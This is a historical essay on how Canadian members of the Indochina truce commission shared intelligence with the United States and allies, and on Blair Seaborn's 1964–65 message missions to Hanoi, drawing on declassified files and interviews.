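Lester Pearson, then Canada's foreign minister, told Heeney to stress that the Americans must keep any information from Canada out of public discussion, or Canada "would have to reconsider the whole policy". Secrecy mattered because Canada needed India's vote, and an open arrangement with Washington would have made it harder to persuade the Indians that Canadian delegates judged each case fairly. The condition also meant that later Canadian ministers could hardly answer a direct question about the sharing without breaking their own government's terms.

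### Instructions for an impartial delegate

The day after Canada accepted, Robert MacKay, the acting head of its foreign ministry, sent instructions to the delegates leaving for the first meetings in New Delhi. In the instructions, which Virdee quotes, MacKay wrote that everyone would assume, correctly, that the Canadians had a Western outlook, but that they should still do their utmost to keep "an attitude of judicial impartiality". He wanted this partly so that the Indians would take Canadian views seriously when the commissions had to vote. He expected to keep friends and allies informed "when appropriate", but he did not intend to let them direct Canada's decisions.

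On reporting, MacKay said the delegates should bear in mind Canada's "obligation and desire" to inform Britain, Australia, New Zealand, the United States and France, and should if possible write their reports in a form that Ottawa could show to those governments. Anything more sensitive could go in a separate telegram marked "for Canadian eyes only". The delegates should also tell Ottawa what they had already given to the allies' local representatives. The ministry was considering a special series of telegrams to speed up distribution.

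These arrangements were sensible for an alliance, but they made sharing the default. Five other governments could read a delegate's ordinary reports, and he had to write a second telegram to keep something back. Including France was particularly awkward because the French command was one of the two parties to the truce, so MacKay was preparing to tell a supervised party what a supervisor was reporting.

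In August the Canadian government said publicly that the commissions had no duty to enforce the ceasefire and that their function would be "supervisory, judicial and mediatory". The statement, which a New Zealand newspaper printed and which is now in the Papers Past collection, described the work as something like a judge's. It did not mention that the foreign ministry had just told the delegates to write for allied readers.

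Canadian intelligence officials took an interest almost at once. The Government of Canada's *JIC 397th Meeting Intelligence Requirements Indochina*, a Joint Intelligence Committee paper, is dated 5 August 1954, eight days after MacKay's letter. Intelligence requirements are questions that officials want collectors to answer. The paper's title does not establish that the committee meant the delegation to do the collecting, although Canada had few other people in Indochina.

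### What the Canadians could see

The Canadians had a great advantage because they could go to North Vietnam. Blair Seaborn, who led the delegation in the mid-1960s, told Virdee that there was "a lot of sharing", largely because the commission's work required regular trips to the North, where the Americans had no access unless they had agents. He said that at least 70 to 75 per cent of his staff were military officers, most of them in teams scattered around the South and the North. Policy Magazine's *The Quiet Canadians*, a review of the diplomats' recollections, reports that almost 2,000 Canadian soldiers and about a third of the foreign service served in Indochina over the two decades, so many people could describe Vietnam when they came home.

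Eayrs divided the information the Canadians passed on into three groups. The least dramatic, which may have done the most harm to inspection, was information about the commissions themselves: what complaints had come in, how the other members were behaving and what was likely to come up next. Pearson supplied some of it in person in December 1954, when he called on the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, and spoke at length about the Canadians' difficulties. Merchant (1954), in *Memorandum of Conversation*, recorded Pearson saying that the Poles had been reasonably cooperative at first but were now bringing in more people and blocking action on complaints from the Western side.

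It was unsurprising that a foreign minister complained to an ally about difficult colleagues. But Eayrs believed that Washington valued the inside information so much because the communist side wanted the commissions to look into American programmes to train armed forces in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. A government that knows which complaint is coming can prepare its answer, or change what the inspectors will find. Virdee cites no case in which a Canadian warning led the Americans or the South Vietnamese to hide something, so the damage is possible but not established. The Chinese exploited the same weakness in Korea, when they learned of a proposed airfield inspection and had the team delayed.

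The Canadians also described conditions in the North. One of their representatives told Americans in Hanoi that the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement that governed there, was stopping people from leaving for the South. He said its officials had deliberately delayed a commission team until they had dispersed a group of refugees. Later the Americans wanted to know about the North's economy, political situation and morale. North Vietnam was a closed society, so even an observant visitor's ordinary impressions were hard to get.

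Eayrs thought military information was the most valuable to Washington. The agreement required ICSC members to check the arrival of soldiers and weapons, so their officers would have seen a good deal without prompting. But Pearson assured Dulles that they had also been "secretly instructed" to use every opportunity to observe military preparations in Viet Minh territory. If Pearson described the order accurately, the officers were to look for military activity even when it had nothing to do with the complaint they were investigating.

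Some of the results were routine. The delegation's officers produced a *Monthly Intelligence Review* from their inspection trips. In one item, the Canadian member at Pakse, in southern Laos, reported that the airfield was being enlarged and that the Laotian navy had three small craft moored in the river, one of them with a .50-calibre machine gun. The item is interesting mainly because it appeared in a regular bulletin that officers on a truce commission themselves called an intelligence review.

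### Did any of it matter to the Americans?

Douglas Ross, a Canadian political scientist who wrote a history of the mission, thought the intelligence was only "marginally significant". The North Vietnamese obstructed the teams and took them on guided tours, and he doubted anyone learned much on these trips. He argued that a foreigner could learn more from the May Day parades and North Vietnamese press articles about the army. Virdee replies that the Canadians had far better access than the Americans and photographed bomb damage, roads, bridges, storage facilities and the locations of strategic equipment.

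The two partly address different situations. Ross's argument works well for formal investigations in the 1950s, when the hosts knew where a team was going and could empty the place first. It works less well for a delegation that was living in Hanoi when American bombing began. The hosts could not hide a burning fuel depot within sight of the city, and a photograph from the ground could help an air force decide whether to hit the target again.

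The best-known example comes from Alje Vennema, who headed the Canadian medical services in South Vietnam. He wrote in a magazine in 1971 that he and his colleagues had given the Americans "any tidbits we picked up" in the summer of 1965. He also wrote that when American planes bombed oil tanks outside Hanoi, the Canadian delegation there photographed the tanks as they were hit. Vennema is a good witness to his own conduct, since he was admitting something embarrassing. But he worked in the South, so his account of the photographs is probably second-hand, and he does not describe what any American officer did with them.

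Evidence that the delegation's reports were used is weak throughout. In July 1965 *The Globe and Mail*, a Toronto newspaper, reported that the Americans had changed their policies and tactics because of Canadian reports from North Vietnam. But Seaborn was also carrying messages to Hanoi for the Americans then, and the newspaper noted that his dispatches got immediate high-level attention in Ottawa and Washington. It is hard to separate the effect of his observations as an inspector from that of his conversations with North Vietnamese leaders as an envoy. American intelligence assessments that cited Canadian reports, and showed what analysts concluded from them, would be much better evidence than a newspaper's summary.

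### From sharing reports to answering requests

In the first two years the Canadians mostly decided for themselves what to pass on. Then the Americans began to ask for specific information. In May 1956 the State Department asked whether the ICSC knew of Chinese, Czech and East German military technicians arriving in North Vietnam, and whether it had heard of military personnel moving into the Chinese and Soviet embassies in Hanoi.

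The CIA asked to question members of the commissions when they came home. Heeney supported the request, but Jules Léger, then the permanent head of the foreign ministry, turned it down because he preferred to keep the policy of "not permitting CIA direct access to our officers". This would have let Ottawa keep choosing what the Americans received. It also suggests that Canadian officials distinguished between handing over a diplomatic report and letting a foreign intelligence service question their people.

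That policy gradually weakened, though Ottawa seems never to have formally reversed Léger's decision. In November 1956 the State Department questioned a former Canadian commissioner in Laos, and Eayrs found other exceptions. He wrote that several years later one CIA officer regularly came to Ottawa to talk to returning members of the commissions.

Much of the later traffic went through the Joint Intelligence Bureau (JIB), which belonged to Canada's defence department until the mid-1960s. A Canadian programme begun in 1953, and later attached to the JIB's successor, collected information by interviewing people who knew communist countries. Virdee found no published account of the programme's operations, but he thinks it probably resembled Redskin, a CIA operation of the same period. The CIA gave ordinary travellers to the Soviet Union a list of things to look out for, such as the colour of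 a factory's smoke or the registration letters on an aircraft, and they did not have to change their route or meet anyone. An inspector with such a list could answer an intelligence service's questions while keeping to his normal schedule and breaking no local law.

The JIB's papers on Vietnam have become public in recent years. Canada Declassified's *Indochina (CDVN)*, an online collection at the University of Toronto, lists 75 items by title and date. They include four issues of a bulletin called *Items of Economic and Topographical Intelligence from Canadian Sources*, from January 1958 to summer 1961. Topographical intelligence usually means facts an army wants before it fights in a place, such as the terrain, roads, bridges and ports. An officer who drove around North Vietnam to inspect ports and border crossings was well placed to provide it, although "Canadian sources" could also include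 traders, missionaries or embassy staff.

The Government of Canada's *JIB Vietnam Intelligence Requirements*, from the defence department's files, followed in October 1961. By then, seven years into the mission, the JIB was drawing up questions specifically about Vietnam. The catalogue does not summarise them, so it is unclear whether they concerned breaches of the truce or matters of interest only to military planners. This is the most important thing to find out from the paper, because it would show how far the bureau's interests had moved away from the ICSC's.

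Canada Declassified lists three papers from two months later called "Sharing Reporting on Indo-China with UK", dated 14, 19 and 27 December 1961. On the 21st a JIB official named McGibbon cabled Trotman, the bureau's liaison officer in London, and a cable came back from London on the 27th. MacKay had already named the British as recipients in 1954, so the papers more likely concern a new or wider route than the start of sharing. Trotman's involvement suggests that reports were now to pass between intelligence bodies as well as foreign ministries.

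Britain had a better claim to information than the United States, because Eden had been one of the two chairmen of the Geneva Conference and the ICSC could report to the conference states when a party obstructed it. Seaborn mentioned sharing with "the co-chairman" as if it were routine. But the other chairman was the Soviet foreign minister, so giving a report only to Britain was a favour to an ally. There is also far less published evidence about what London received than about what Washington received. One foreign ministry memorandum that Eayrs found bears the note "Passed to UK-US-Australian agencies by JIB", which suggests that all three sometimes got the same material.

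The Australians seem to have valued the Canadian reports. Brian Toohey and William Pinwill, in their history of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service, say that the service's main business with the Canadians in the early 1960s was acquiring the reports on North Vietnam that Canadian members of the commission "discreetly" produced.

The delegation's intelligence work came up at a senior level in Ottawa on 21 March 1962. Canada Declassified's *Memorandum for the Intelligence Policy Committee* (1962) refers in its subtitle to the "Intelligence Gathering Activities" of the Canadian delegation in Vietnam. Officials probably would not have chosen those words if they believed the delegates only sent home diplomatic reports. The memorandum is in the foreign ministry's files, so the diplomats knew about the activity too. The title does not show whether the committee was being asked to expand the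 work, restrict it or simply note it.

The work was still under discussion the next year, in the Government of Canada's *Canadian Intelligence Collection in Vietnam*, dated 31 July 1963. Twelve days later Rolfe Kingsley wrote to McGibbon at the JIB. McGibbon wrote to Kingsley on 25 June 1964, possibly in reply (Canada Declassified, *R. L. McGibbon (JIB) to Rolfe Kingsley, Attache, United States Embassy*). The Canadian bureau and the American embassy in Ottawa thus corresponded directly through the two men. Embassies give the title of attaché to military officers, civilian specialists and intelligence officers, so Kingsley's title alone does not show which he was.

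### What the new files add to Eayrs

In 1983 Eayrs already knew most of the story, including Heeney's offer, Pearson's condition, the American requests and the visits from the CIA. He also had one document with an intelligence bureau's distribution note. For the later years he relied more on what people told him. The released files extend the documentary record into the early 1960s and show that officials repeatedly wrote about intelligence collection in Vietnam as a subject in its own right.

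The Canadian historian Timothy Andrews Sayle assessed these files in "But the Story Was True", a research note in the *Canadian Historical Review*. He writes in the abstract that they "reveal new information and confirm old assumptions", and he argues that historians of Canadian foreign policy should treat intelligence as part of their subject. Canada Declassified's online collection *Canadian Intelligence Activities in Vietnam* reproduces the abstract and eighteen documents that accompany the note. Sixteen are internal papers from 1954 to 1964, eight of them from 1961, and the other two are ministers' comments on the affair from 1967 and 1970.

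This pattern may reflect what the government has released more than what the delegation did. The year 1961 may have been the busiest, or only the one with the best-preserved file. The sixteen papers stop in mid-1964, before the American bombing of the North, so they cannot confirm what Vennema wrote about the oil tanks. Virdee could not establish when the sharing ended, only that it must have stopped by the time the mission did. He also found no evidence that Canada intercepted communications in Indochina after the Second World War, though such work would be among the last things a government disclosed.

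Relevant records are still being released. In 1973 the Canadian diplomat William Thomas Delworth wrote an internal study of Canada's policy on Vietnam from 1962 to 1966, which the national archives released after a request made in 2023. Canada Declassified describes it as an account of how the foreign ministry tried to support an American ally while keeping the neutrality that the commission demanded. It covers the period of the letters to Kingsley and the first years of the bombing, so it is a good place to look for what senior officials thought of the collection.

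### The accusation of May 1967

Gerald Clark, an associate editor of the *Montreal Star*, made the most damaging public charge after returning from Vietnam in 1967. The Press' *I.C.C. Canadians Allegedly Spied* (1967), a Reuters report from Montreal, quotes him as saying that Canadians on the ICSC were "functioning as spies" when they should have been international civil servants. He said Canadian officers were betraying their trust by acting as informants for American intelligence agencies, giving them first-hand observations of North Vietnam, including the effects of American bombing.

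The foreign minister, Paul Martin, replied on 10 May that the delegates "are not engaged in any clandestine or spying activities". The government added in its statement that the delegates, like the other members of the commission, had a "quasi-diplomatic" task, which included observing local conditions and talking to the authorities in both North and South Vietnam.

Clark was wrong about the delegates' status. They were Canadian diplomats and soldiers under Canadian instructions, not international civil servants. There is much stronger support for his account of what they did. Vennema later described giving information to the Americans, Eayrs documented requests from the State Department and the CIA, and the JIB was corresponding with the American embassy. Clark's specific claim about bombing is less well documented than his general one, but Vennema's story and Virdee's account of the photographs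 both support it.

Martin's answer relied on the word "clandestine". The Canadians travelled openly, under their own names, on trips that the North Vietnamese had approved, so in that sense most of their work was not clandestine. But an officer can observe openly while following secret instructions about what to observe, and Pearson had told Dulles that Canadian officers had such instructions. Martin's ministry also had a five-year-old memorandum on file that called the work intelligence gathering.

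Tommy Douglas, leader of the New Democratic Party, asked Pearson, who was now prime minister, in parliament whether any Canadian military personnel had ever turned over "photographs, tape recordings or other information" to the American authorities. Pearson denied that the delegation was conducting clandestine operations. Douglas had asked whether Canadians handed over information, but Pearson answered about how they obtained it. He almost certainly understood the question, since he had approved the arrangement with Washington himself. Virdee reads the answer as an implicit admission that Canadians had shared information, but it is safer to say only that Pearson avoided a direct lie about it.

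The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation also alleged that the American embassy in Saigon received Canadian reports before Ottawa did. MacKay's instructions make this quite plausible, but also make it much weaker evidence that the delegation was out of control. He had assumed that delegates would give information to allied representatives locally, and asked only that they tell Ottawa afterwards what they had handed over.

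On 5 January 1970, more than two years after Clark's article, Martin's successor, Mitchell Sharp, wrote about the matter to Ian Wahn, who chaired the parliamentary committee on external affairs and defence. Sharp's letter is one of the two ministerial statements in the collection that accompanies Sayle's note. The files that could have settled Douglas's question remained secret for decades more.

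### Was it any different from what the others did?

Seaborn defended the arrangement by telling Virdee that the other members "perfectly well knew what we were doing", and that the Poles were watching South Vietnam for anything that might interest Moscow. "We just did not talk about it," he said. The commission already had enough to quarrel about. Eayrs, who had done more than anyone to expose the arrangement, also refused to call it spying when Virdee interviewed him in 2003.

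There are good arguments for this. The Geneva powers deliberately chose one member from each camp, and they could not have expected Canadian or Polish officers to set aside their alliances. The agreement did not forbid delegations from reporting home or sharing information. If Canada had kept silent while Poland reported to its allies, the arrangement would have become lopsided. Ross went further and dismissed the idea of objective commissioners as a myth that only Canadian journalists and some academics believed. But he also noted that Canadians had orders to take great care not to compromise their public image of impartiality, which suggests that the government valued that image.

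The defence is stronger for reporting home than for collecting on request. A delegate who reports home writes down what he has learned in his work for the commission, whereas one with an intelligence requirement may choose where to stand, what to photograph or whom to talk to in order to answer somebody else's question. The subject of the question therefore matters. Some of what the Canadians passed on was information the commissions needed anyway, but some was useful only to an ally.

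| What the Canadians supplied, or the Americans asked for | Where the evidence comes from | Did the commission need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Minh delays while refugees were dispersed | Eayrs, from a Canadian report | Yes, civilians had a right to move |
| Arrival of foreign military technicians | American request of May 1956 | Yes, the agreement restricted incoming military personnel |
| Airfield and armed boats at Pakse | The delegation's *Monthly Intelligence Review* | Partly, for the commission in Laos |
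| Morale, politics and the economy in the North | Seaborn's interview with Virdee | Mostly not |
| Photographs of burning oil tanks near Hanoi | Vennema, probably second-hand | Not for the use the Americans could make of them |

The request about technicians shows that a question from outside can be legitimate. If the Americans had good information that Chinese soldiers were arriving at a certain port, the ICSC should have wanted to hear it and send a team. The material Washington gave Ottawa could have helped the inspectors this way. Eayrs, however, thought the Americans supplied it so that the Canadians could argue the American case inside the commissions. It probably did some of both, because a well-founded tip about a violation by the North was useful both to an honest inspector and to someone arguing the American case.

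Canada's embassy in Cuba is a useful comparison. The United States seems to have asked for the embassy's reports soon after closing its own in Havana in January 1961. Canadian diplomats covered Cuban politics, the economy and the armed forces, and had reported as early as August 1960 that there was little opposition to Fidel Castro. Virdee treats the two operations as much alike, but the Canadians in Havana had never claimed to judge between Cuba and the United States. In Vietnam, the North Vietnamese let Canadian officers into northern ports and towns because the officers belonged to a body that was supposed to supervise both sides.

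The objection became much stronger once American planes were bombing the North. In 1956, information about an airfield went to a friendly government with an interest in Vietnam. Ten years later, similar information went to a government at war with the country where the inspector was staying, and it could help that government choose a target. The original instructions do not seem to have anticipated this. The limit MacKay had set was that allies should not direct Canada's decisions. It protected the delegation's votes but did not restrict how a belligerent could use its observations.

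It is difficult to show that sharing information with Washington and London made inspection worse. The North Vietnamese were already obstructing teams in the first months, when they could have known little about Heeney's offer. Their dispersal of refugees also gave them a reason to obstruct that had nothing to do with espionage. Hanoi kept admitting Canadians for years after newspapers had accused them of spying. Seaborn thought the Poles assumed that the Canadians informed the Americans. Perhaps Hanoi had assumed the same from the beginning and had already decided what to let the Canadians see.

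## What did Blair Seaborn carry between Washington and Hanoi, and what came of it?

Blair Seaborn, who headed the Canadian delegation to the ICSC, went to Hanoi six times between June 1964 and October 1965. On four of those visits he delivered messages from the American government, which warned North Vietnam to stop supporting the war in the South and offered it little to negotiate about. Pham Van Dong, the North Vietnamese prime minister, met him in June and August 1964 but not on later visits. No peace talks followed. Seaborn's own reports on the North were probably more useful to Washington than the replies he brought back, because he found that Hanoi expected to win and was far from collapse.

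American and Canadian government papers both cover the channel. The Pentagon Papers, the US Defense Department's secret history of the war, include a volume of cables and analysis called *Settlement of the Conflict*. Delworth's internal study of 1973 gives the Canadian side, and its chapter on the first visit is online as the University of Toronto's *Seaborn First Mission*. Delworth was not a detached historian, since he had visited Hanoi every six weeks or two months in 1963 and early 1964 and shared his ministry's irritation with the Indians, the Poles and sometimes the Americans.

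### Why Washington wanted a commissioner

Hanoi had shown interest in talking through a Canadian before Seaborn. In November 1962 his predecessor, G. E. Cox, called on Prime Minister Pham Van Dong, who said he wanted some contact with the authorities in Saigon, "however minor". Dong then took Cox for a walk in the garden without advisers or interpreters. Ottawa took almost four months to answer Cox's report. It warned him of the "dangers of excessive involvement" and told him not to negotiate on anything outside the ICSC's mandate.

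In spring 1964 the Americans were in more of a hurry. South Vietnam had been unstable since the overthrow of its president, Ngo Dinh Diem, the previous autumn, and Washington feared that the North was planning a major move to exploit this. It wanted to warn Hanoi that the United States would not leave, and it needed a messenger whom American officials trusted and North Vietnamese leaders would receive. According to Delworth, the Canadian commissioner suited the Americans especially well because he could travel to Hanoi without attracting much attention.

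Planning for the mission was under way a month before the high-level meetings that produced it, which Delworth dates to the end of May. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, reported in a telegram of 1 May that he had flown to Ottawa the day before to see Lester Pearson, now prime minister, and Paul Martin, the foreign minister. They agreed that Seaborn should spend much more time in Hanoi than earlier commissioners and get to know its leaders, starting with President Ho Chi Minh. Rusk's first request was that Seaborn find out whether Ho felt overextended or was confident of Chinese support.

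Cox was due to leave that summer, and the Americans preferred to brief his successor in Ottawa rather than through their embassy in Saigon, so the Canadians brought the change forward by a few weeks. Seaborn was 40 and had recently been second-in-command of the Canadian embassy in Moscow. There he had helped Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, reach British and American intelligence, according to Donaghy's *Blair Seaborn Obituary* (2019). Donaghy thinks this may be how Seaborn came to be well regarded in Washington.

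The Americans asked for "faithful transmittal of the messages in each direction" and did not require Seaborn or his government to agree with the messages. Ottawa, which called the operation Bacon, added conditions. Seaborn would remain a Canadian diplomat under Ottawa's control and report to Ottawa, which would draft his instructions, review the substance of each message and pass on his reports. But Canadian officials spelled out these conditions only on 9 July, after the first visit, when the Americans seemed in danger of forgetting them.

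Seaborn's post gave him a lawful reason to be in Hanoi. A new commissioner was expected to pay introductory calls there, and the ICSC sometimes met in the city. Delworth writes in the University of Toronto's *Seaborn Third Mission* that the commissioner had "legitimate and indeed independent reasons" for going at any time. Ottawa worried that he might go too often. Earlier commissioners had travelled north less, and a sudden run of visits could have made Saigon suspicious or the Americans look too eager. The Canadians therefore told Washington about each trip well in advance, so that the Americans would not ask for an urgent visit just after Seaborn had returned from a routine one.

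The North Vietnamese knew what Seaborn was doing, because Pearson had given him a letter to show them. The secrecy was aimed mainly at South Vietnam, which Canada and the United States supported. Pearson also wrote a friendly letter of introduction to General Khanh, the South Vietnamese prime minister, in case Saigon began asking about the trips. Ottawa feared that senior South Vietnamese generals might be hostile enough to endanger Seaborn if they learned he was talking to Hanoi for Washington.

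### June 1964: the prime minister listens

Pham Van Dong received Seaborn on 18 June for an hour and a half. They spoke French without an interpreter. A State Department summary written the following year describes the two men as alone, but Seaborn reported at the time that Lieutenant-Colonel Mai Lam was in the room. Mai Lam was the second-ranking member of the North Vietnamese army's liaison mission to the ICSC.

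Seaborn showed the prime minister Pearson's letter and then gave him the American message. The United States wanted no military bases in the area and did not seek to overthrow the government in Hanoi, but it held that government responsible for the guerrilla war in the South, and American patience was running out. Seaborn pointed out that Yugoslavia and Poland had prospered from good relations with the West while remaining communist. He also said that if the conflict grew, North Vietnam would suffer the greatest devastation.

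Pham Van Dong did not interrupt, and then set out what he called a just solution, under which the Americans would withdraw and South Vietnam would become neutral like Cambodia. The National Liberation Front, the communist-led movement fighting the Saigon government, would take part in settling the South's future. Reunification would come later and peacefully. "We are in no hurry," he said. He denied that the Front would take over a coalition government, and he was certain that his side would win.

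The sharpest exchange came near the end, when the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, said he was glad to hear that the Americans did not intend to attack the North. Seaborn corrected him, saying that they did not want to but might have to if North Vietnam pushed them too far. Pham Van Dong answered that his country was one of several socialist countries and that its people would stand up and fight. Seaborn thought this was the closest the prime minister came to hinting at outside help.

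The prime minister had no specific message to send back, but he said he looked forward to another conversation and that Seaborn would certainly meet Ho Chi Minh then. P. R. Kreisberg, a State Department official who reviewed the contacts in November 1965, thought the tone of this first meeting gave some hope that a second might get closer to arranging real discussions. He also noted that neither Seaborn nor the prime minister had raised the possibility of direct contact between Washington and Hanoi.

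### August 1964: an angry reply

Canadian officials soon began to wonder whether the Americans were still interested in the channel. William Bundy, the State Department's senior official for the Far East, told the Canadian ambassador in July that Seaborn was "the sole reliable channel available to the USA". But Seaborn found the Americans in Saigon casual about his next trip, and on 3 August he asked his ministry whether the Americans had lost interest. Delworth covers these weeks in the University of Toronto's *Seaborn Second Mission*.

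On 5 August American aircraft bombed four patrol-boat bases and an oil depot in North Vietnam in response to reported attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 and 4 August. Historians now generally believe the second attack never happened. Seaborn's visit was already scheduled for 10 August, so the Americans rewrote his message to address the crisis. In the new version they accused North Vietnam of deliberate and unprovoked attacks and said that if it persisted, it could expect "to continue to suffer the consequences". The next day Rusk asked the Saigon embassy to have Seaborn drop the words "to continue".

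Ottawa made larger cuts. It told Seaborn to leave out two points unless he saw a particular use for them. One was that North Vietnam knew what it had to do to restore peace. The other was that the Americans had ways of measuring North Vietnam's part in the war and would be watching how it responded to what Seaborn said. Canadian officials thought the points unclear and possibly compromising, and they complained to Washington that they could not be "unthinking mouthpieces". They had good reason to object to the point about measuring. The ICSC existed to judge whether each side was keeping the Geneva agreement, so a commissioner who talked about American monitoring would have raised the question of whether he was doing some of it himself.

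Pham Van Dong heard the message on 13 August, this time with two other North Vietnamese present, and was extremely angry. He said the Americans were carrying the war to the North because they had reached an impasse in the South, and he also blamed President Johnson's election campaign. According to Delworth's summary, he warned that a war in North Vietnam would spread to all of Indochina. In Seaborn's near-verbatim record, the phrase is "the whole of Southeast Asia", a wider threat because it includes Thailand, where the Americans were sending more aircraft.

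Yet when Seaborn asked Pham Van Dong whether the channel was still useful, the prime minister said "without hesitation" that it was and that he wanted to keep it open. Seaborn was mildly encouraged but doubted that Hanoi would soon use the channel to propose anything, because he thought Pham Van Dong really believed that events were going his way.

### December 1964 and March 1965: only the colonel

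Before his third visit, Seaborn asked the Americans for something more specific than another version of the June message, either an offer or a warning, but they gave him neither. Johnson had by then won his election, and Washington thought Hanoi should make the next move. The text that Bundy supplied on 3 December had Seaborn express personal concern about the growing risk of war between North and South, and suggest that this was a good time for Hanoi to send any message it wished. But when the Canadians asked whether he should imply that Washington would like to hear proposals, the State Department emphatically said no.

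Ottawa was disappointed and angry but decided that refusing might be riskier than going ahead. Seaborn travelled with the other two commissioners. He exchanged pleasantries with Pham Van Dong at the theatre, but his only real discussion was with Colonel Ha Van Lau, the head of the liaison mission, who hardly reacted. At Washington's request, Seaborn had not asked to see senior leaders and had only let it be known that he was available, so this reception was not quite a snub.

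The Canadians learned months later that U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, had been trying that autumn to arrange a meeting between American and North Vietnamese representatives in Rangoon. Delworth wondered whether Washington had kept Seaborn passive to see if the North Vietnamese would mention Rangoon themselves, but he found no document to support the idea.

When Seaborn made his fourth visit, American aircraft had been striking North Vietnam since 7 February. This time Ottawa asked whether the Americans had a message. They offered a statement on Vietnam that John Cabot, the US ambassador to Poland, had read to his Chinese counterpart in Warsaw on 24 February. Hanoi almost certainly knew of it already, and Pearson feared that repeating it would devalue the channel further. He agreed only on condition that Seaborn could decide on the spot whether to deliver it, as Delworth recounts in the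 University of Toronto's *Seaborn Fourth Mission*.

Seaborn asked to see the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, who was "too busy", so on 4 March he read a French translation of the statement to Colonel Ha Van Lau instead. Lau thought it contained nothing new and said that the Chinese had already reported on the Warsaw meeting. Seaborn noticed that a diplomat named Stawicki had no trouble seeing the prime minister for a farewell call. He concluded that Hanoi now had "very little interest" in the Canadian channel. Washington was more cheerful, because its position had reached Hanoi and the channel remained open.

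In June 1964 the prime minister had treated Seaborn as a way to reach the President of the United States. Nine months later Ha Van Lau, whose ordinary job was to deal with the ICSC, received him as a truce commissioner with routine business.

The bombing is one likely reason. On 3 March Mai Van Bo, North Vietnam's representative in Paris, told the French foreign ministry that Hanoi had been ready to consider some kind of negotiation until American actions changed this, though he had an obvious interest in blaming the Americans. The other likely reason is that Seaborn had brought almost nothing new since June, so the prime minister did not need to hear him in person. The December visit, which came before the main air campaign, suggests that the channel was already losing importance.

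### May to October 1965: exposure and an end

The fifth visit went better than Pearson expected. When he read the plans for it, he bet one piastre, the local currency, that nobody in Hanoi would talk to Seaborn. The Americans had paused their bombing from 12 to 18 May. In April, Pham Van Dong had published his Four Points for a settlement, which included the withdrawal of American troops, but it was unclear whether Washington had to accept the points before talks could start.

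Ottawa wanted Seaborn to ask Hanoi to clarify the Four Points. Delworth explains in the University of Toronto's *Seaborn Fifth Mission* that no Canadian minister could have told parliament he had sent a man to Hanoi without instructions to do so. The Americans wanted Seaborn to discuss the points only if the North Vietnamese brought them up. In their own message, the Americans regretted that Hanoi had not responded to the bombing pause and suggested that each side might reduce its military activity in step with the other. Ottawa gave way, telling Seaborn that it was "reluctantly prepared to acquiesce" in the more timid approach.

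Seaborn saw Ha Van Lau on 1 June and the new foreign minister, Nguyen Duy Trinh, on the 3rd. Trinh was the most senior person to discuss the war with him since August. He called the American offer of unconditional talks "deceitful", because the United States was still sending troops and bombing the North, and he showed little interest in the message. Seaborn pressed him on the Four Points, and Trinh stayed deliberately vague. (The analysis in *Settlement of the Conflict* places both the pause and this visit in 1964, but the cables behind it have the right year.)

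The Americans had again withheld information from the Canadians. On 18 May, just after the bombing resumed, Mai Van Bo had told the French that American withdrawal could come at the end of a negotiation rather than before it. Bundy gave Ottawa a short version ten days later and a fuller one only on 7 June, after Seaborn had left Hanoi. With the full account, Seaborn could have asked Trinh whether Bo's statement was official policy. Pearson wrote to Martin that the Americans should have told the Canadians before the trip.

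The secrecy broke down that month, beginning with disclosures by Canada. On 7 June Martin told the House of Commons that the Canadian commissioner had gone to Hanoi and met the foreign minister, and three days later he told a parliamentary committee that there had been several such trips. On 17 June President Johnson took a piece of paper from his pocket at a press conference and paraphrased Seaborn's report to show that Hanoi would not negotiate, indicating that it came from a foreign diplomat acting for him. According to Donaghy, Seaborn reacted by saying, "My God, he's blown my cover!"

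Seaborn had already advised Ottawa on 10 June to discourage the Americans from using him again. He wrote that the messages were producing nothing and were increasing North Vietnam's hostility to the United States and its annoyance with Canada.

Seaborn's last visit, from 30 September to 5 October, was for an ICSC meeting. Ottawa recommended against special instructions and Washington agreed, so he carried no message. The most senior official he talked to was Mai Lam, who had sat in on the first conversation sixteen months earlier. Mai Lam delivered what Delworth calls "the usual diatribe". Shortly afterwards, the head of the Canadian ministry's Far Eastern Division wrote to Seaborn that the operation had failed to serve its original purpose. Delworth includes the letter in the University of Toronto's *Seaborn Final Mission and the End of Bacon*. The lack of a message on the last visit may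 explain why The Canadian Encyclopedia's *James Blair Seaborn* counts five visits and Donaghy counts six.

### What Seaborn reported, and who read it

Seaborn was also told to study the people he was talking to. In an outline of May 1964, the Americans asked him to look for war weariness, factions in the party and government, differences between politicians and soldiers, and signs that Hanoi wanted contact with the West. They also asked him to judge how much influence the Chinese and the Soviets had. These intelligence requirements went well beyond the routine sharing of Canadian reports with allies, because Washington wrote them for one named commissioner before he left for his post.

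He answered them in a cable of 22 June, after three days in Hanoi. He found no sign of war weariness. The city was austere but less run-down than he had expected, and he saw queues but no malnutrition. The Vietnamese and East Europeans he met avoided discussing the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, but the French representative in Hanoi told him that it worried North Vietnam's leaders, who feared falling fully under Chinese control. A guide at an exhibition on ten years of North Vietnamese progress talked for at least half an hour without mentioning foreign aid. Seaborn warned that it would be unwise to count on exhaustion, factional disputes or the attraction of economic benefits to make Hanoi compromise. He also stressed how little anyone, especially someone new to Asia, could learn from a short visit to a closed society.

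Some of this came from the ICSC's inspectors. Seaborn cited officers from the team sites who had been in the North over the past year. They said that consumer goods were still scarce but had become much easier to find, and they had seen no open discontent. The officers were there to supervise a truce, but Seaborn used their impressions to help answer an American questionnaire. Nothing in his account suggests that they did anything secret or even knew where their remarks would go.

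Seaborn's reports reached American policymakers. He planned to show his first cable to Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador in Saigon, as soon as he got back, and Ottawa shared the full texts with Washington. William Sullivan, the State Department official who had briefed Seaborn, called the assessment "a sobering picture" and placed it among the least optimistic views then circulating in Washington. It was a useful correction to several newspaper columnists, who had been writing that the North was close to collapse, but it does not seem to have changed American policy.

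Seaborn's later reports were of more direct military interest. In August he described air-raid drills, slit trenches, brick bunkers and reported plans to evacuate women and children. In December he noted that nobody was digging new shelters. Washington was considering air strikes, and could judge from these details whether Hanoi expected them. In March 1965 Lodge's successor, Maxwell Taylor, cabled Washington with Seaborn's impression that the first raids had not seriously worried the North Vietnamese. Seaborn thought they saw the raids as an attempt to gain bargaining power before a conference that the Americans badly wanted, and so thought it best to wait.

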